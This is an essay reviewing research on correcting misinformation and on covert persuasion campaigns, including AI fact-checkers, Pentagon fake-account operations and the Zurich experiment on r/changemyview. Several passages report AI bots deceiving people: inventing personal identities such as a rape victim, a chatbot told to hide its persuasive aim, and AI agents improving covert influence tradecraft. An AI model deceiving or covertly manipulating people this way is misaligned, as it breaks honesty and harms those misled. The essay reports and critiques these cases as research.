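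Tom Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In an early draft covered by Poynter (2016), they reported showing 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and finding one backfire, again on Iraqi weapons. By the time they published in 2019, they had tested over 10,000 people on 52 topics and concluded that none of the corrections caused backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

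In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan himself calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and notes that it appeared in only two of the pair's own five experiments. He thinks false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the claims, and the people who need the corrections don't see them. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

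Poor measurement may account for some of the reported backfires. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2021) links them to questions that people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next. If a person might answer 3 one week and 5 the next for no particular reason, some scores will rise after a correction by chance.

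A separate worry is that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar, and so more believable. This led to the common advice not to repeat false claims. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration of this effect came from an unpublished manuscript, in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and half an hour later misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports failing to replicate a similar result from 2017. A campaign probably takes little risk by naming the rumour it is answering.

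Corrections can also fail without backfiring. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of false claims about science and found that corrections had an average benefit of only 0.11 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reply that this average mixed two kinds of effect that should not be averaged together. They calculate that 35% of the papers citing the result use it as evidence that such corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The dispute is about whether corrections help, not whether they backfire, since even the lower estimate is positive.

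### When the average hides the people at risk

Even a rare backfire could be serious in a campaign against terrorism, because a few people do all the killing. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (2020), Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues tested for backfire in an online experiment with 886 American Muslims, separate from their trial of a live campaign.

Each participant read one paragraph. The control group read about political systems in general. The others read one of nine counter-narratives, each pairing one of three speakers (the US government, an imam or an Islamic State defector) with a social, political or religious argument. The speaker described the group's cruelty to civilians in the social argument, called its members power-hungry liars in the political one, and quoted the Quran against killing in the religious one. Participants then rated statements such as "I would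 consider joining this group" from 1 to 7.

On average, the counter-narratives slightly reduced support for Islamic State. The defector's political argument lowered it most, by 0.79 points compared with the control text. The imam's social argument lowered it by 0.49 points, and none of the other seven messages had a significant effect by itself.

Participants had also answered two questions about their need for closure, meaning the wish for firm answers and a predictable life. Earlier research, including studies of imprisoned members of terrorist groups, links this trait to support for political violence. Bélanger and colleagues therefore treat people who score high on it as at greater risk of radicalisation, and expected them to show reactance, the angry urge to reassert a freedom when someone seems to be taking it away. The effect of five of the nine messages depended on need for closure,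 and Bélanger and colleagues conclude that these messages increased support among those at greater risk. The five include all three religious arguments and the imam's social argument, which had worked well on average. None of the political arguments showed a significant reversal.

An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and then rate their support for a violent group from 0 to 100. For 9,500 of them, support falls from 10 to 6. The other 500 were already drawn to the group, and their support rises from 60 to 80. The average change is:

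**0.95 × (−4) + 0.05 × 20 = −3.8 + 1.0 = −2.8 points**

An evaluator would report a success, even though the improvement came from people who were never likely to join and those who might join are now keener. Analyzing the smaller group separately is hard. In a trial with 1,000 participants, that 5% would be 50 people, 25 who saw the video and 25 who didn't, so researchers could reliably detect only a very large shift, of about 0.8 SD.

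The experiment is best treated as a warning that needs replication, partly because its five reversals are not independent confirmations. Bélanger and colleagues compared all nine messages with the same control group, roughly a tenth of the sample. If the certainty-seeking members of that group happened to dislike Islamic State unusually strongly, every message would seem to have made such people more supportive.

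The reported follow-up tests also compare people with high and low need for closure who read the same text. Establishing backfire would require directly comparing people with a high need for closure who read a counter-narrative with those who read the control text, which the tests don't do. The pattern might partly mean that the messages worked only on people who are comfortable with uncertainty.

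The sample is odd too. Nearly half had completed a postgraduate degree, and average support for Islamic State was 3.03 out of 7, which is surprisingly high and may mean that some people answered carelessly. Disliking unpredictable situations is also a very weak sign of danger, since many harmless people dislike them.

Bélanger and colleagues recommend in one place that governments stop using counter-narratives, and in another that they use them only after careful consideration. The second recommendation fits the evidence better. They also suggest narrower targeting, or perhaps one-to-one conversation, so that a message that suits most people doesn't reach those it might harm. A chatbot could provide such conversations, but this experiment didn't include any.

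The closest evidence on AI comes from DebunkBot, whose average effect was smaller among the most committed believers but didn't reverse. However, its participants were paid volunteers discussing a theory of their choice, and giving up a theory about the Moon landing is easier than leaving a movement that provides friends and a purpose.

### Resenting the messenger

People can accept a correction and still turn against whoever delivered it. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated their factual beliefs but then distrusted the source, or found a new way to blame the other side. Bélanger and colleagues cite a field experiment in which social pressure to vote made people angry at the sender. If organizers measure only whether people believed a campaign's first message, they won't notice that those people have stopped listening.

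Most signs so far from AI experiments point the other way. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale when GPT-4o argued them out of a conspiracy theory, and by 0.52 points when it argued them into one. The debunking model also seemed more adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement while the other could flatter it.

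How much people like the messenger is therefore a poor measure of a campaign's quality, and a developer who trains a chatbot to earn high ratings may make it too agreeable to correct anyone. These participants had also agreed to talk about the theory. People who hadn't asked for an argument showed small signs of resentment. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot became slightly less willing to recommend it, and AI-written replies to hateful posts on X may have made some users more toxic.

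### Telling good judgement from suspicion

To measure general distrust, researchers have to test people on true content as well as false. They increasingly use signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. A hit means believing a true headline, and a false alarm means believing a false one. Some researchers instead define a hit as catching a false headline, which reverses the sign of the bias measure below.

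The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader an impression of how plausible it is. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap. The reader believes everything above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader's answers:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discernment, or how well the reader separates true from false. The number c measures response bias, or where the reader sets the threshold for believing a claim. It is positive when the reader is generally reluctant to believe claims and negative when the reader is generally ready to believe them.

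The formulas can be applied to the earlier example of two campaigns that both cut belief in false headlines from 40% to 30%:

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either campaign | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After a campaign that improves discernment | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After a campaign that only makes people suspicious | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |

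For the suspicious readers, the calculation is:

**d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.25 + 0.52 ≈ 0.78**

**c = −½ (0.25 − 0.52) ≈ +0.14**

They are no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and have only raised their threshold for believing a headline. The value of c also rises a little after the useful campaign, because people believe fewer headlines overall, so a change in c isn't harmful by itself. A campaign could keep c at −0.14 by raising belief in true headlines to 75% and lowering belief in false ones to 35%, which would give a d′ of 1.06.

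A simpler method subtracts the percentage of false headlines people believe from the percentage of true ones they believe, but it can mislead near the ends of the scale. Suppose belief in true headlines falls from 98% to 90% and belief in false ones falls from 50% to 40%. The gap widens from 48 to 50 points, which looks like an improvement, but people now reject five times as many true headlines, and d′ falls from 2.05 to 1.53. Pfander adds in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that evaluators have usually reported discernment alone, which can hide an increase in general scepticism.

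The harm also depends on how much of what people read is false. Suppose that 95 of every 100 articles someone reads are true. The campaign that only makes people suspicious lowers belief in true and false articles alike by ten percentage points, so the reader rejects 9.5 more true articles and only 0.5 more false ones. That is a lot of true information to lose, though it may still be worthwhile if the false article concerns a dangerous cure and the true ones concern football transfers.

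### Why fact-checks and prebunks give different results

The main evidence that corrections cause general distrust comes from experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites as a reason for concern. About 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of post had two versions, one of them redesigned to avoid side effects. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

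In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements, but four of the six also reduced belief in the true ones. In Poland, the effect on true statements was similar and the benefits were smaller. There were no significant effects in Hong Kong. The redesigned versions generally did no better than the originals.

The effects differed a good deal between types of message. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11, so people became more discerning as well as more sceptical. News coverage that warned of misinformation without saying how common it is lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 and in true ones by 0.13, so people became more sceptical but barely more discerning. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all of these effects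 had disappeared.

Studies of prebunking have had more favourable results. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Prebunking games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or credulous overall.

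These findings are compatible because the two sets of studies tested different lessons with different questions. A prebunking video teaches people to recognise a specific trick, such as scapegoating, and the test often includes posts that use it and posts that don't, so people can apply what they learned. Hoes and colleagues chose true and false statements that seemed about equally plausible and had little to do with the posts people had just read. General advice to be careful gives readers no way to tell which of these statements are true, so the easiest response is to trust all of them less.

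This explanation also suggests a limit to prebunking's benefits, since real falsehoods don't always use the trick that a video taught, and some true reports do. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analysed experiments on two prebunking games and found that, when the true and false items were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and just called more of everything false. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, regards the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues as a direct rebuttal to this earlier, smaller re-analysis. The meta-analysis does have far more data, but one of its lead authors, Sander van der Linden, also develops prebunking campaigns, and an average across 33 experiments doesn't guarantee that each video is harmless. In the survey across 12 EU countries, viewers mislabelled neutral items more often after watching the campaign's videos.

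Field studies often can't settle the question because they leave out true content. Van der Linden and colleagues asked Instagram users about a single manipulative headline. Without a genuine headline as well, nobody can calculate d′ or c from the users' answers. Adding one would double the length of the quiz, but it would show whether people who spot fearmongering also see it in genuine headlines.

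### Constant correction by machines

A fact-check reaches most people rarely, but an AI assistant could correct the same person several times a day. Even an accurate one would make many mistakes at that rate. Suppose it checks 1,000 posts, of which 950 are true. It catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags only 5% of the true ones:

**false posts flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45**

**true posts flagged: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5**

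More than half of the warnings would be wrong. Users who believed them would reject true posts, and users who noticed the mistakes might start ignoring the warnings that were right. Checking only posts that someone already doubts would help, because a larger share of those are likely to be false.

Warnings can also change how people judge the posts around them. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. This effect is the opposite of general distrust, but it is also harmful if the checker has missed a false headline. AI agents could produce either effect, depending on whether people take a missing warning as approval or frequent warnings as a sign that little can be trusted.

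Researchers have surprisingly little data on whether defences against misinformation also make people distrust true content. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares several defences on this measure. It cites increased scepticism for fact-checks and media-literacy tips, and lists the effect of dialogue with AI as "not reported". The paper's own written briefing left people's belief in true content roughly unchanged, but the average improvement in their judgement was not significant.

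The follow-ups to the DebunkBot experiments have the same gap. Costello and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people who had discussed one political attack became more sceptical of conspiracy theories about others. That is welcome if they have learned to ask for evidence, but people who have stopped believing anything unusual would also score well, and they would miss a real cover-up. Asking about some true conspiracies as well would distinguish the two.

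*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 participants for a month. They judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web. Their accuracy improved by 21% with the AI's help. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at detecting fakes.

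The decline seems to fit better with people relying on the AI and making less effort themselves than with general distrust, since suspicious people would catch more fakes. But the study was small, participants judged only four new items at a time without help, and they saw different items in different weeks. Boredom or a harder batch could explain part of the decline. A comparison group that judged the same items for a month without talking to an AI would help separate these explanations.

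AI might also reduce distrust by telling people when something they doubt is true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which users of X asked its AI assistant, Grok, to check a claim, typically by writing "is this true?" Grok gave a clear verdict in response to 19,042 of these posts, and judged the claim true in 51.4% of those cases, so much of the demand for fact-checking on X seems to come from people who doubt accurate information.

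Most existing systems don't serve these people. Only 11% of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact rate a claim as true or mostly true. On X, volunteers who write Community Notes can mark a post as "not misleading", but the platform's rules prevent these notes from appearing under posts. Volunteers had still written 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which confirming accurate content strengthened belief in it, and people were more willing to engage with a confirmation than with a refutation.

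Grok's verdicts can be wrong. Another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones in the cases Perplexity could resolve. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question, since some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted. Leaving those out raised the share of true verdicts slightly, to 53.2%. Wack and Warren counted the answers but didn't measure whether anyone believed them, so it remains to be tested whether a machine that answers "true" as readily as "false" would improve its users' judgement.

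## Hidden sponsors and what happens when they are exposed

People can also turn against a campaign because they discover who was behind it. A young British Muslim who dislikes the government's counter-terrorism policy may skip a video from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, but watch the same video on a youth channel. If he learns that the Home Office paid for the channel, he may trust the government less and start to doubt other youth channels too.

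Naming the sponsor can also make a campaign less persuasive. The US State Department posted openly under its own name in "Think Again Turn Away", and outside experts doubted that the audience would believe it. In the online experiment by Bélanger and colleagues, none of the three messages from the US government significantly reduced support for Islamic State, while one from a defector and one from an imam did.

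A sponsor who cares only about results could compare the two costs like this:

**hiding pays if: gain from hiding > chance of exposure × loss if exposed**

Suppose the city with the clinic rumour is unpopular. Its video lowers belief in the rumour by 2 points under the city's own name, and by 5 points under the name of an invented residents' group. If a local reporter has a one-in-five chance of finding out, hiding the city's role is worse on average only if exposure does harm equivalent to more than 15 points (3 ÷ 0.2).

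The city could measure the gain with a quick survey experiment, but the loss is much harder to measure because it comes later, affects messages the city hasn't written yet, and may fall on people who had nothing to do with the video, such as real residents' groups. The comparison also leaves out whether deceiving people is wrong. Many critics would object to the deception even if nobody ever found out.

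### The Home Office and "This Is Woke"

The Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) has worked since 2007 on Prevent, the British government's programme against radicalisation. Its contractor Breakthrough Media, a London company, produced campaigns that other organisations presented to the public as their own.

Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* describes two covert campaigns. Help for Syria, a 2013 website that seemed to come from three Muslim charities, encouraged people to give money instead of travelling to Syria. Fightback Starts Here, from July 2015, had the Federation of Muslim Organisations in Leicester as its public face. A federation spokesperson told the Guardian that the campaign came from the grassroots, unlike Prevent. Another later said Breakthrough had approached the federation, then paid for and organised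 the campaign.

The Guardian and a report by CAGE, a civil liberties group that campaigns against Prevent, revealed both arrangements in May 2016, but the work continued. In 2019, security officials admitted that a Facebook page and Instagram feed called This Is Woke, which described itself as a "media/news company", was a Home Office counter-terrorism project, according to Middle East Eye's *'This Is Woke'*. Breakthrough had made the content.

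The page mixed videos about icebergs, pangolins and dating apps with others about Islam. One of the videos about Islam, arguing that people should blame extremism and not Islam for terrorism, drew 1.7 million views. In another video, on the question "What is fake news?", a young panellist said that "online, we can never know who the source is". RICU's internal documents describe its audience as British Muslims, particularly males aged 15 to 39.

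Some of the people on screen didn't know the source either. Elif Kalin, one of the women interviewed on a London campus about wearing the hijab, said the crew told them the film was for International Women's Day. Asad Dhunna, who also took part, knew that Breakthrough had government contracts but not that this was a Prevent project. Had he known, he said, he "would have asked a lot more questions".

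The Home Office defended RICU in 2016, saying its work involved vulnerable communities and hard-to-reach audiences, so it had been important "to build relationships out of the media glare". The department said it was as open as possible about how RICU operated, and that its guiding principle was whether partner organisations were happy to talk publicly about their work. In 2019 it refused a freedom of information request about This Is Woke, partly because an answer could expose people helping to prevent terrorism.

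Someone who speaks out against Islamic State may indeed become a target, but that is a better reason for withholding a contributor's name than for hiding the sponsor from the audience. The guiding principle also fails if an organisation doesn't know whom it is working with. A former employee of one of the Syria charities said that Breakthrough had refused to say who was funding the website, and the charities eventually stopped answering its emails. But the Leicester federation said that it had taken no money and was happy to support any campaign against all forms of extremism.

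In *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* (2016), CAGE says it objects to the government secretly sponsoring some community voices and misrepresenting others, not to campaigns against extremism. It also writes that RICU "has already created an atmosphere of mistrust", which is plausible, but it offers no survey or other measurement. Prevent was already unpopular with many Muslims, so a survey taken only after the exposure couldn't have separated the effect of the secrecy from the effect of the policy. The Home Office's evidence is no better, because 1.7 million views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

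### From fake people to bought views

The best-documented American case involves accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in the summer of 2022. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes nearly five years of covert campaigns aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The operators invented people with computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets, and tried to start hashtags and petitions. They mostly promoted American interests and attacked Russia, China and Iran, though some of their messages opposed extremism. Some groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a strong sign of automation.

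Hardly anyone responded. The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. A rare success was a video about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their link to the US military. This doesn't prove that openness attracts followers, since those accounts may have been older or better promoted. But the covert accounts clearly didn't gain an audience by hiding their sponsor.

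Graphika and Stanford did not say who ran the covert accounts. Three months later, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked them to "individuals associated with the US military". The Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of its covert online work. The Intercept (2026) found that some of the openly military websites the fake accounts had promoted were still running but no longer named US Central Command as their sponsor. They instead said that they were "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government".

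Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 investigation, has since traced what look like the successors. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) identifies seven connected news sites in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. The sites buy advertising and don't appear to use fake people for promotion. Posts from their main X accounts have had more than 67 million views.

Most of those views went to Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that closed after about two years. Its 227 tweets drew over 56 million views, or about 247,000 each. Its English-language mirror posted similar material and averaged 18 views per tweet. X has no full public archive of its ads, so DiResta infers ad buying from such patterns. But Google's ad archive shows that General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a long-standing Pentagon contractor, has advertised all seven sites. DiResta cautions that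 this doesn't prove who commissions or edits them.

Entorno Diario's promoted articles were largely accurate. DiResta checked 42 of them with the help of two language models and found one major factual error, which confused a Colombian gang with a Mexican one. The slant came from what the editors chose to include and how they combined it. About 70% of 553 recovered pages mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region favourably. One article linked the murder of a woman in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to a hospital further away. The murder and the delay both happened, but the article implied far more than those facts support.

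These sites are hard to class as overt or covert. The funding notice is on their About pages but not on their social media profiles, and several of their ads on Meta's platforms lacked a required disclaimer. The campaign was in effect covert for most people who saw it on X. DiResta found only one user who correctly identified American government funding. Other users could tell that something was wrong but suspected people who weren't involved. One asked whether the Arabic site was "Zionist", and a group blamed Entorno Diario's posts on "bodegas", or bot farms, run by defenders of a government.

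In June 2026, The Intercept found another site, La Tilde, which mixes personal finance guides with praise for American military efforts and relies heavily on AI for its content (*The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, 2026).

According to DiResta, Pentagon officials worried in 2022 that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information they spread was true. Neither the 2022 investigation nor DiResta's measured whether this happened. The campaign's tweets averaged half a like each, so most of the intended audience may never have noticed the campaign or its exposure.

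### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The Pentagon's campaign against China's Covid-19 vaccine used the same kind of fake accounts for a much more dangerous message. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on X, most created in the summer of 2020, that posed as Filipinos and told readers not to trust masks, test kits or vaccines from China. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military used fake accounts to suggest that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and that Islam therefore forbade it. Sinovac, the manufacturer, said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs. One officer who took part told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

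Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that Facebook employees had easily spotted the accounts. The military promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda, but the campaign continued until spring 2021, when President Biden's National Security Council ordered it to end. Some deceptive posts appeared after that.

Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Duterte threatened to jail those who refused vaccination. It's unclear how much the posts contributed to the low vaccination rate, if at all, because many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over a dengue vaccine, and many also distrusted China.

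Exposure also can't have caused the low uptake, because Reuters only revealed the campaign three years later. A false message does harm while people believe it, and discovering its sponsor may do a different harm later. Critics of the campaign often treat these two harms as one.

The discovery led the Philippine Senate to hold a hearing in June 2024, where its foreign relations chair, Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document in which the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned the vaccine's safety, and called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities". A Pentagon spokesman still denied that the military was responsible for the worst posts Reuters had cited, and wouldn't say whether contractors were.

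It is unclear whether ordinary Filipinos lost trust in the United States or in vaccines. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* asserts the damage in its headline, but it is an opinion piece. The health experts Reuters consulted pointed to Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme to look for Osama bin Laden. When the ruse became public, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and some attacked its workers. If the comparison holds, a sponsor will underestimate the damage because much of it falls on nurses and patients.

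The Pentagon responded partly by tightening oversight. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and they face limits on messages to whole populations. But in its audit the Pentagon also criticised GDIT for "sloppy tradecraft", meaning that it had hidden the accounts' origin badly. In February 2024 GDIT won a $493 million contract to continue providing covert influence services.

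AI agents could fix some of the flaws in that tradecraft, such as repetitive wording or posts that all appear in the same second, but not all of them. X linked more than 150 accounts to Central Command and its contractors through internet addresses and browser data, which better writing doesn't change. Reuters also interviewed more than two dozen people, including officials and contractors, and people would still know about a campaign run by agents.

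### The undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich have already tested covert AI persuaders on the public. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum has 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). It bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell its users or moderators about the experiment.

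For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and the researchers published it after a random delay. Some replies also drew on a model's guesses about the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's past posts. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had "provided informed consent", according to instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

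The bots claimed, among other things, to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The bot claimed an identity of its own in 43% of them, a broad category that includes jobs and nationalities as well as trauma. The bots were also more adversarial than human commenters and cited outside sources more often.

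The bots reportedly succeeded several times as often as human users, measured by the "deltas" that the forum's users award when a reply changes their view. This measure counts public concessions by people who had asked for an argument. It also doesn't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from that of the personal histories the bots invented, and a person who lied as freely might also have done better than the honest users.

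The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said that they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone, and that they gladly help researchers who ask first.

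Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, threatened legal action. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

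Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. This is the right question, but it remains unanswered because nobody in these accounts measured trust before and after. Counts of new posts and deltas in the months around the announcement would give a rough answer.

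### Does it matter if people know it is an AI?

One way to test the researchers' claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is to measure how much less persuasive an AI is when people know it is an AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told each participant, at random, that the author was an expert AI, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label had so little effect.

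The one exception was older people, who responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, and used messages built on evidence. An AI label might do more damage to a personal story, which depends on someone having lived it.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated an AI author as less competent, preferred vaccine messages from health authorities, or judged the same argument less persuasive when it came from an AI. Most of these findings are about people's opinions of the message, and people can rate a message lower and still move towards its conclusion.

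Disclosed bots can also work in groups. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) report that their bot had this effect even when users knew it was an AI. The University of Zurich partly funded the study. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70% of participants who could follow a bot in a small experimental network did so at least once, although they knew it was a bot. Both results suggest that people don't simply ignore a bot once they know what it is, though neither study directly tested persuasion on Reddit.

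The most direct test for chatbots comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner explaining that they were talking to an AI. The third saw the same card with added text that said the chatbot was there to change their opinion, named the position it would defend, quoted its instructions, and revealed that these told it to hide its goal.

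| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "This is an AI" | 13.1 |
| "This is an AI", plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. Revealing the aim and instructions cut the effect by about half.

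### What is left to hide

If a label reduces persuasion so little, a campaign whose chatbot supplies facts has almost no reason to pass the chatbot off as a person. Other methods do depend on hiding the AI. A bot can't credibly say "I am a survivor of sexual assault" under an AI label, and 200 labelled accounts can't pass for 200 neighbours. So the Zurich researchers were partly right. Disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, because the forum bans AI comments and many of their bots' claims would have become absurd, but it would probably have weakened the bots' arguments much less. A label might also deter people from starting a conversation, which these experiments can't show because all the participants were paid to take part.

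Hiding the chatbot's aim, however, gained about 6.8 points per conversation in the British experiment. With the one-in-five chance of exposure from the city's example, a campaign would have to lose the equivalent of 34 points when exposed before disclosing the aim became the better choice. A campaigner who thinks only about results will therefore willingly label the chatbot but hide its aim.

However, the third card may overstate how much honesty harms a campaign. It disclosed both an intention to persuade and an order to conceal that intention, and people may have reacted mainly to the order. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the card as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts. Costello and colleagues warned people only that a debunking chatbot would try to change their minds, and the warning made no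 clear difference. A campaign that wants to be open should test its own wording before deciding that disclosure would do too much harm.

The experiment is also one of the few to measure what people think of a campaign once they know its methods. Compared with participants who saw only the AI label, those who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties against it, by 0.35 points. They also felt more manipulated, but not significantly angrier. These effects are modest, given that the campaign had just admitted telling its chatbot to hide its purpose.

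But these people knew before the conversation began. Someone who finds out afterwards has already changed their mind under false pretences, and may resent it more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told everyone the truth in a debriefing at the end, but they measured all the outcomes they report before it. They could have measured the damage from exposure directly by asking a few more questions after the debriefing.

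### Who is speaking and who is paying

People can know that a speaker is an AI without knowing who sponsors it. If La Tilde put an AI label on every article, a reader in Bogotá would learn that software wrote the guide to saving money and the praise for the American military, but not that the site has links to the Pentagon. Conversely, if a charity puts its name on a leaflet without mentioning that a model drafted it, readers still know whom to hold responsible.

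Sponsorship is also harder to discover from the message itself. Entorno Diario's promoted posts drew about 31 replies from Grok after 24 users asked it to check claims about mining, deforestation, espionage and other subjects. One user questioned Grok over four tweets and concluded that livestock farming, not Chinese demand specifically, was the main cause of deforestation in Bolivia. This checking was useful, but none of the Grok replies that DiResta reviewed from across the network identified the sites as funded by the American government.

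DiResta sees this more as a limit of the question "Is this true?" than as a failure of Grok. Most of the facts were true, but readers also needed to know that a government had paid to show them these facts, and that its editors seemed to have left out anything good about China. A fact-checker who examines one post at a time can't see that pattern, even if every answer is accurate. One user asked, in Spanish, who was paying to advertise the tweet. An assistant could help answer that by checking the site's About page and looking up its ads in Google's archive, which is roughly how DiResta traced the network.

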